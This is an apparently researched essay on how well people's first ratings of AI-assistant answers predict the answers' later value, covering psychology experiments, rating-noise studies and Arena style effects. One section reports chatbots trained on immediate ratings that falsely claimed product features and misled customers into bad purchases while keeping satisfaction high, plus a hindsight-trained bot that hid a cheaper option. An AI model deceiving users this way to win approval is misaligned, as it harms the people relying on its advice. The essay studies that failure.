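Asking raters to think harder and explain their choice might help them overlook less, but Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that it can backfire. They asked some of a group of 49 students to analyse why they liked or disliked various strawberry jams. Those students' preferences agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' preferences did. People can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so lower agreement does not necessarily mean worse judgement.

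*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore measured whether people were happy with their own choices. The researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and privately chose one to take home.

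Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The researchers telephoned an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of the 43. They asked whether each student still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it.

The students who had given reasons were later less satisfied with their posters. They scored −0.26 on a combined scale with an average of about zero, compared with +0.26 for the others. Yet they had been at least as enthusiastic when they chose, initially rating the posters they took home about 8.4 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.9 for the other group. The initial ratings alone gave no sign that giving reasons did harm.

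Wilson and colleagues think that some merits are easier to put into words than others. The students who gave reasons listed about twice as many good points as bad about the humorous posters, and their ratings closely followed what they had written. Over the next few weeks they presumably forgot their reasons and went back to seeing the posters as they normally would.

This explanation fits only part of the evidence. If switching posters caused all the dissatisfaction, students who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as happy as those who chose one without giving reasons, but they scored −0.10 against +0.23. The groups were small and the students chose which group they ended up in, so the difference may not mean much, but it doesn't support the explanation. The harm also seemed greater among students who had taken few art courses, although the evidence for that difference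 was weak.

Wilson and colleagues expect reflection to do little harm when people can easily name the real reasons for their preference, as with a can opener. The students who chose without writing an analysis were later more satisfied than those who wrote one, which is mildly encouraging about first judgments.

### When the later judgment is mistaken

The poster study uses later satisfaction as its standard, but people can also misjudge experiences they have already had. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose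 which of the first two to repeat.

The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus 30 seconds more, but 22 of the 32 students chose it. They had reported their discomfort throughout by adjusting a meter that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the meter was at 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it then fell by an average of 2.7 points during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

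On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. Choice had a correlation of 0.16 with judged duration and 0.80 with remembered discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst and last moments. They cite a similar pattern among patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The procedure took from 4 to 69 minutes, but its length did not significantly affect patients' later judgments of how bad it had been.

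Kahneman and colleagues reject the defense that a better memory could be worth another 30 seconds of pain since it can last for years, because none of the students mentioned such an advantage. They also doubt that anyone who could have a dry towel after 60 seconds would prefer to keep a hand in the slowly warming water. They did not test this, but it is hard to disagree with them.

As in the toaster example, remembered utility differed from experienced utility, and the students made their decisions based on what they remembered. Ratings of advice could also reflect memory rather than experience. Suppose a tenant gets angry letters from the landlord for two months, then worries for another two weeks but gets a friendly call during that time. The tenant might remember this more favorably than if everything had ended after the two months. A company that asked for a rating only at the end would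 miss the extra two weeks of worry. Asking the tenant every week how things were going would give a better record of the experience.

### From posters and players to text answers

Feature fatigue probably carries over to answers that people work through, such as meal plans or instructions for setting up a router. A plan with thirty recipes seems to offer more than one with seven, but the cook may care more about the shopping once they have to do it. The effect is less likely with answers that people skim, because they can skip paragraphs they don't want but can't take unwanted buttons off a player.

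The poster result is most relevant where raters have to explain their votes and the answers differ mainly in style or feeling. A rater may prefer one message of condolence without knowing why, then switch to another because its merits are easier to list. With some other kinds of advice, having to explain may improve the rater's judgement. If the tenant tried to explain why the landlord had no claim, they might realise they had never checked for an inventory.

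The impact bias applies only when the later value of an answer depends partly on how the person will feel. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may judge which answer is wise by the misery or relief they expect. They are much more exposed to the bias than a programmer who expects a patch to fix refunds, because the programmer's prediction is about code.

The cold-water result applies to later ratings of long episodes, but not very well to a first rating of a short text. The tenant can reread answer A before rating it, so they don't have to rely on memory of its worst and last lines. A long conversation falls between the two. A warm closing message might improve someone's rating of an hour of bad advice, but these experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

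The experiments also don't show how often first judgments fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong. Answer A includes an assurance that it will turn out well, which a poster lacks, so first ratings of text could be less accurate than first judgments of posters. On the other hand, a user can often check an answer within minutes, while someone predicting how they will feel two months after a break-up has to wait two months to find out.

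## The same answer rated before and after its consequences are known

The simplest way to check a first rating is to ask the same person to rate the answer again after using it. Few researchers have done this with AI assistants. Gebreegziabher and colleagues followed eight people through two weeks of ordinary use. Liang and colleagues gave 200 people a five-minute shopping exercise in which all buyers found out whether their purchase was what they needed.

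### Eight people over two weeks

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation is about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE shows a short form for rating the answer from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and other qualities. If the user later opens an email in Gmail that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the original question and answer again, with a summary of the user's related activity, and requests a second rating. In the researchers' example, a student asks where to go on a cheap summer trip, rates the suggestions, and rates them again when her booking confirmation arrives.

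BITE recorded 182 conversations. The participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Ratings of all five qualities became less favourable, counting a higher harmfulness rating as worse. Only the fall in trust was significant at the usual .05 level, and only narrowly. Five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one such result when nothing has changed, so this is weak evidence on its own.

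The clarity figures look much stronger than their p-value of .068. If 29 ratings fell and none rose, a test that treated them as independent would give a p-value far below .001. The test gives .068 when four people's averages fall and nobody's rises. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore seem to have tested one value per person, which is sensible when a few people supply many ratings each. All 29 falls may also have come from only four people.

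The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant, a realtor, confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed, and another source confirmed this. A second participant followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand parts of it, and ended up with less food than expected (though this conversation was not rated through BITE). Some revisions were upward. A teaching assistant discussed a school project with an AI assistant, read several papers on the subject, and then raised the answer's ratings for relevance and accuracy.

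The policy case is more convincing than anything in the table because it involves a definite error that the participant could not see on first reading but saw later. But it is only one case, and we can't tell from the table how many of the other falls had a similar cause. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, so the study covers few decisions with lasting consequences. An email is also a rough proxy for an outcome, since a person can open a message about hotels without having booked one. Most importantly, nobody rated an answer twice without a possible outcome in between, so we don't know how far ratings would have fallen anyway.

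### What changes when the outcome is known

Liang and colleagues wanted to know what happens to an assistant if developers train it on later ratings instead of first ones. They begin by defining what a conversation is worth to the user. After it ends, the user acts and things happen, and each step has some value *r*. The total is:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so later events count a little less. The foresight value is the average U that the user expects, given what they believe after reading the answer. The hindsight value is the average U over outcomes that a separate model of the world generates without access to the conversation.

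Suppose answer A persuades the tenant that they have a 90% chance of winning at the tribunal, when the real chance is 30%. Winning brings £900 and losing costs £60. The foresight value of refusing the landlord's £400 offer is 0.9 × 900 − 0.1 × 60 = £804, so refusing looks better. The hindsight value is only 0.3 × 900 − 0.7 × 60 = £228, so the tenant should accept. A more confident answer could raise the foresight value further, but an answer can raise the hindsight value only by getting the tenant to do something better, such as taking the offer.

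Liang and colleagues think hindsight ratings help even if the model of the world is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant writes. Training therefore doesn't reward the assistant for encouraging those errors. With foresight ratings, training rewards the assistant for making the user too optimistic.

They also prove a limit on the error in comparing two assistants when the evaluator sees what happens for N steps after the conversation. The error is at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) times the difference between the best and worst possible value of a step. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and about 0.05 when N is 50. So a short wait guarantees little when the important consequences come late, as they do for a tenant whose hearing is months away. The proof assumes that evaluators judge what they have seen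 correctly, apart from random mistakes, and real people may not.

### A simulated shop

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product to test the idea. A customer chooses among three items, each with a price and eight features, and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

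The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy an item without the feature they need. Otherwise, it is the lowest available price for an item with that feature, divided by the price they paid. If a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The researchers used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers. Each simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its purchases and picked the shop whose service it preferred. In one version, it picked before finding out whether it had bought the right thing, and in the other, called partial hindsight, it picked afterward. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

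The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a version of RLHF that uses a reward model, while DPO trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Ratings used in training | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
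| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. Since −1 is the only negative score a customer can get, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, even though their satisfaction was close to the maximum. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and utility. Immediate ratings had the same harmful effect in tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

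In one transcript, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and claimed that it had 8K, although the product details did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which was the correct choice.

Training with hindsight still left some incentive to mislead. In another case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and was satisfied, never learning about the cheaper machine. The customer's utility was only 0.81 (770/950). Similarly, a tenant who accepts £400 may be happy with the advice if they never find out that the landlord had no inventory. Liang and colleagues also tried showing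 simulated customers the full details of every option, which aligned satisfaction with utility, but people rarely get that much information about options they rejected.

Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios to test whether a language model rates chatbots as a person would. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using the model to stand in for the average customer in a simple shop, but the majority preference doesn't show how far the 30 people agreed with each other.

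### Two hundred shoppers

The experiment with real people compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Half of the 200 participants used each version, across ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had to find a product with a particular feature, could ask the chatbot about that feature and prices, and then decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

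| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. The later ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale, and most of one chatbot's customers had something to regret. A company that compared these chatbots by first rating would conclude that customers liked them equally well, and might release whichever was cheaper to run.

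In terms of the earlier sum, R = P + S, the most likely explanation is that customers made similar predictions about both chatbots, and that the predictions were too high for one of them. A false claim about 8K resolution reads much like a true one, and customers had no way to check it.

Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings tended to have better outcomes from their purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among people who used the other chatbot. First ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide when an assistant is honest and a poor one when it is not. This is a problem for developers who want to use first ratings to find out whether their assistant is honest.

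Unlike the BITE study, this experiment has two ratings from people who used a chatbot trained with hindsight, and their average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. So being asked a second time did not by itself make these participants much more critical, unless good news about their purchases cancelled out the effect.

On the other hand, nobody spent any money or took a television home. Participants gave the second rating minutes after the first, right after learning whether the purchase was correct, so they could hardly overlook the outcome. In ordinary life, people may not find out for months, or may not connect a bad outcome with the advice. The models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024. A current assistant might make fewer false claims or more convincing ones, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Finally, the researchers designed the shop so that the chatbot had important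 information that the customer could not see. The results show that first ratings can fail badly under those conditions, but not how often those conditions arise.

A study with a longer follow-up found a milder change. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people set goals with an AI chatbot or a questionnaire, or were in a control group. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot got an average recommendation score of 6.83, compared with 5.47 for the questionnaire and 4.73 in the control group. Its lead over the control group was 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. The chatbot was still ahead, but the first scores had exaggerated its lasting advantage. These scores were for a whole tool rather than a single answer, and some of the initial lead may have been enthusiasm that wore off.

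### How much would ratings change anyway?

People sometimes change their ratings even when they have learned nothing about an answer's consequences. If a programmer prefers one of two patches on Monday and the other on Thursday without running either, the change is noise. We need to know how much of this noise to expect before we attribute a change in ratings to consequences.

The most relevant figures come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants chose between pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had called an answer "much better", they stuck with it 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer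 "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

A little algebra helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose that a person usually prefers one answer, and that each vote has a probability *p* of matching that preference. Ignoring ties, two votes agree if they both match it or both miss it, so:

Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a single vote reflects what a person usually thinks four times out of five (*p* = 0.8), two votes will agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and disagree almost a third of the time.

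In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar amount of noise when they asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and they were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Answers A and B in the deposit case also have different strengths, so we might expect the inconsistency of votes on them to be nearer the upper end of that range.

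Scores can be unstable too. In a collection of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers suggest that people have no real preference about such a reply and give a number only because the form requires one. That seems plausible for a greeting, but it isn't the whole explanation. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

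Some judgments change less when repeated. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators were highly consistent when they rated the similarity of two answers a second time, even after a substantial delay and with the answers in reverse order. This may be because similarity is a more factual matter than preference.

The overall ranking of models can also be stable even when individual choices are inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models side by side. When participants both scored and ranked the models at the end of a conversation, they ranked their highest-scored model first in only 68.8% of trials. But across all participants, the four models finished in the same order after the first reply as after the full conversation, typically about five messages long. For a developer who only wants to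 know which model people prefer, a first rating was about as good as one given a few minutes later. Participants had not yet acted on anything the models wrote, so these results are evidence about noise in the ratings, not about how ratings change once the consequences of an answer are known.

These figures give us a fairer standard for first ratings. Suppose 100 people vote between two answers, use one, and vote again after they know the outcome, and 60 of them still prefer the same answer. If 68 would have stayed the same with no news at all, 32 would have changed their votes anyway, so the outcomes account for roughly eight of the 40 changes. This estimate is uncertain because the 68% comes from just ten people.

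Noise should also go in both directions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences by whether they found a turn of phrase annoying, then saw 80 of the sentences again without warning. One person kept 61 of their labels and the other kept 67. One of them changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is about the even split we would expect from chance.

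By that standard, it is not surprising that participants in the BITE study changed their relevance ratings in 54 of 71 cases, since a five-point scale gives people many chances to move by a point for no reason. The direction of the changes is surprising, because noise alone would not make trust fall 32 times and rise only 8 times. The ratings could have fallen because of experience with the answers or because of something about being asked again.

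### Can we rely on the later rating?

So far, we have treated the later rating as the better one. It is based on more information, but it also has weaknesses, some of which would make first ratings look worse than they are.

One is hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that an outcome was predictable once we know what it was. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain some of their participants' revisions. A tenant who loses at the tribunal may feel that anyone could have seen the importance of the inventory, and mark answer A down for missing something obvious. This matters a lot if the rating is meant to show whether the answer was good advice at the time, but less if it is meant to show how much the answer turned out to be worth, because then the outcome is supposed to count. The remedy is to have people record their predictions before the outcome is known, so that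 hindsight can't change them. For example, the tenant could write down a 90% chance of winning when they first read answer A. A developer could then check whether people who give themselves a 90% chance win about 90% of the time.

People may also rate advice by whether they were lucky. Suppose the tenant's real chance of winning is 70%. Refusing the £400 offer is worth 0.7 × 900 − 0.3 × 60 = £612 on average, so it is good advice for anyone who can afford the risk. But three in ten of the people who follow it will lose. If winners rate the advice 6 out of 7 and losers rate it 2, the average is 4.8. If everyone who accepts the £400 rates that advice 4, refusing correctly ranks higher on average, though it would rank lower on the losers' ratings alone. Averaging over many people with similar problems removes most of the effect of luck. When there are too few similar cases, an expert could instead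 judge the answer using only the facts available when the tenant asked, without knowing who won.

Memory is a problem whenever weeks pass between reading an answer and rating it. The tenant may forget what was in answer A, or credit it with something a friend suggested later. One BITE participant used an assistant's travel itinerary to find attractions and hotels but changed the schedule and consulted other services. A few months later, anyone would struggle to say which source each part of such a trip came from. BITE's practice of displaying the original exchange is a good remedy, and asking people which parts of the answer they used would also help.

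The hardest problem to rule out is that the second question makes people more critical. One participant told Gebreegziabher and colleagues that the repeated surveys drew attention to how affirming the assistant was and led them to take its praise less seriously. That may well be better judgment, but it came from taking part in a study, not from the consequences of an answer. BITE's follow-up also asked whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which might encourage them to look for a reason to do so. One of the people who labelled annoying phrases became harsher without any such prompt, marking 5.6% of the sentences in one group as annoying in the first batch and 10% in a second batch on a different day.

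Researchers can easily avoid some of this by asking the same question in the same words both times and hiding the earlier rating. To measure the rest, they need some people to rate the answer again before learning the outcome. Researchers can't withhold a tribunal's ruling from half the tenants, but they can choose at random whom to contact the day before the hearing and whom the day after. Suppose the average first rating is 5.5 in both groups, and the second rating is 5.1 before the hearing and 4.2 after it. Then 0.4 points of the fall would have happened anyway, and the ruling accounts for the other 0.9.

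## Preference votes: the effect of length and formatting

Public voting sites have far more data than the BITE and shopping studies. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The French government runs a similar site called compar:IA. With hundreds of thousands of votes, analysts can estimate how much a few extra headings help an answer win.

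But votes alone contain no later value. They can show that people favour long answers, but not whether people are right to.

### Separating style from content

A long answer can win because it is long or because a better model wrote it. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate the two in *Does style matter?* (2024). Arenas use the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, except that each model, rather than each answer, gets a score *r*. LMSYS added a term for each of four visible differences between the answers, a method it called style control:

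P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four *z* values measure how much the answers differ in length, headings, lists and bold text. Each γ is a coefficient, estimated from the votes, for how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length, the calculation starts with the difference divided by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

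Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An extra 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. Analysts then rescale the ratios so that one unit of *z* is one standard deviation.

Suppose the tenant's answer A has 540 tokens and answer B has 60. The difference in length divided by the total length is 480/600 = 0.8. If the standard deviation of this ratio is 0.4 (an invented figure), *z* is 2. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so length adds 0.249 × 2 = 0.498 to the log-odds that A wins. If the models are equally strong and the answers have the same formatting, the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^−0.498), or 62%.

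If A's model won 62% of such votes, an analyst who left out the length term would rate it about 87 points higher than the other model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Including the length term would make the two ratings equal.

This works because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some votes and shorter ones in others. However, the formula cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that tend to come with it. If long answers are more likely to mention the inventory, the length coefficient will include some of the benefit of mentioning it. LMSYS gave the example of reasoning problems, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

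A single score per model is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ, which resembles distinction bias. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard, but it matters to a company measuring how much its new version improves on the old one.

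### Do longer answers still win?

Researchers noticed the effect of length in training before arenas adjusted for it. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement. Dubois and colleagues (2024) corrected for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference model. Their version estimates how often the assistant would win if the answers were equally long. Style control adapts this idea to human votes.

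When LMSYS introduced style control, it found that length mattered much more than formatting. With the control applied, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers have more lists.

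In later studies, voters still mostly favoured longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of comparisons, while those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. For *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI systems each train an assistant from the same base model, then asked people to compare the assistants. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

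These percentages include any difference in quality between the models. The coefficients from the formula are a better guide to what goes with length and formatting once each model has its own score:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | RSI Arena, second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
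| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two RSI Arena columns are imprecise because they come from only about 800 and 1,100 votes. In the first round, the plausible range for length runs from just below zero to 0.37. The coefficient for bold text disappeared between rounds, which suggests that a small set of votes is a weak basis for ranking individual features.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had enough votes (137,293 in French, covering 116 models) to analyze length, formatting and language together. A difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52%. For bold text the figure was 11%, and for lists it was too small to distinguish from zero. Their length figure is not directly comparable with the coefficients in the table because they used the difference in tokens rather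 than the ratio.

Some of these estimates depend heavily on which other factors the analyst controls for. Bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues considered only formatting, and 11% when they added length and language. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did not control for formatting in *Worth the Wait?*, a different analysis of compar:IA votes. They found that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its opponent won 13.9 percentage points more often. A developer who wants to know how much voters like length therefore needs to decide whether to include the effect of the lists and bold text that tend to come with it.

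The main contrary evidence comes from *The State of HUMAINE*, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. It covers 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026 from people in Britain and the United States, who talked to two models before choosing one. The more verbose model had slightly lower odds of winning (an odds ratio of 0.96, where 1 means no difference), and winning answers were if anything a little more concise.

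Prolific appears to have measured verbosity with a language model's judgment rather than a word count. If that model classified long but informative answers as thorough rather than verbose, the result would mean that people dislike padding, not that they are indifferent to length. This reading fits the comments of participants, who praised some models as "more thorough" but complained that the same models produced "walls of text". The way verbosity was measured may not explain all of the difference, because the sites also attract different people and Prolific's participants judged whole conversations.

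Arena has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The site has since changed the correction, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In August 2025, it went back to the formula without style control for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it added terms for two other influences on votes in ordinary chats: an advantage for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the earlier replies.

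### Reward models and automatic judges

A reward model trained on votes like those in RSI Arena would tend to score longer answers higher, unless its developers corrected for this. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues gave each AI system the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. Five of the ten assistants then wrote longer answers.

The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had come last, changed the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against a reference assistant shrank from 207 points to 35, even after the adjustment for style. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed near the top although its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so longer answers were not the only way to win more votes.

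Language models that act as judges raise a similar concern. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Yet in RSI Arena, the ten assistants ranked in almost the same order by human votes as on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores chat answers (a rank correlation of 0.95). Scores on one competition-mathematics test were almost unrelated to the votes (0.10). An automatic judge may therefore be a good substitute for voters but favour long, well-presented answers as they do, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence that an answer is useful.

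### Citations that do not support the claim

It is easier to check whether a citation supports its claim than to judge how much of an answer's length is useful. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209).

The researchers then used a language model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had almost the same coefficient as irrelevant ones (0.285 and 0.273). If answer A linked its statement about the landlord to a page on disputes with builders, the tenant would have to open the link to discover that it was no help.

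In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the answers they checked. Answers that people considered more useful tended to have less accurate citations.

An irrelevant citation doesn't support its claim, so the preference for answers with irrelevant citations is better evidence that a surface feature misleads voters than the preference for length is. It isn't proof, because the estimates are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims, some of them useful, and a page that doesn't support a particular sentence could still interest the reader for another reason.

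In the same votes, the length coefficient was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. People apparently wanted less extra text when they needed only a date or a name. The type of question would probably matter less if they were choosing the longer answer by habit.

### The same words, shown at a different speed

The way an answer appears on the screen can also affect a vote. From March to May 2026, compar:IA sometimes reused old answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to request a new answer, which appeared gradually, or display a stored one. The stored answers typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

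Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. The same texts won 57% of those votes in the first case and 29% in the second. In explaining their votes, voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call a text complete, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, when it appeared all at once.

A text's later value should hardly depend on how quickly it appeared. The result also shows why we should be careful with people's explanations for their votes. Voters called these texts "incomplete", which sounds like a judgment of the text itself, although no words had been removed.

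There are limits to how far we can generalise this. The ten most frequent prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for reuse, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. A voter who watches one answer appear beside a finished one also sees an unusually strong contrast. When both answers were stored, each received fewer thumbs up than a new answer would have, but the drop was about half as large as when only one was stored.

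The longer wait does not explain why the slower answers won. Chen and colleagues also studied delays caused by busy servers and found no detectable benefit from a longer wait when both answers appeared gradually. Scale AI had found that slower answers did better and suggested that people might take the delay as a sign of thought. *compar:IA* (2026), by the French site's designers, suggested instead that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because server delays are less likely to go with better answers.

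When the first exchange took twice as long, the chance that a visitor asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. The ranking doesn't reflect this drop, because someone who finds both answers slow can still vote for one of them.

### Is length overrated?

Votes alone can't show whether voters give length too much or too little weight. In RSI Arena, the longer answer wins 72% of votes. If the longer answer also later proved more useful in 72% of pairs, voters would have given length about the right weight overall. If it proved more useful in only half the pairs, they would have overrated length, and if it did so in 85%, they would have underrated it.

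Several results suggest that longer answers often deserve to win, at least when the alternative is very short. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since 200 extra tokens can double the length of a short answer but barely change that of a long one. But we would also expect it if people want enough information and then lose interest in more. In RSI Arena's first round, more than a fifth of the last-placed assistant's answers had fewer than 150 characters. Someone who asked for help with a deposit could reasonably prefer almost any longer answer to one that short.

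Removing the effect of style also did not make rankings better predictors of measured ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. If length and formatting only misled voters, removing their effect should probably have raised the correlations, so the adjustment may have removed some real differences in quality. However, benchmarks do not measure the later value of an answer, and a model that does well on science questions may still write a letter that a tenant cannot follow.

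Formatting can also help people use information. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember material and apply it to new problems, and made learning feel less demanding. The studies used teaching materials, whose writers presumably knew what to emphasise. Bold text would be less helpful in answer A if it emphasised that the landlord had no claim.

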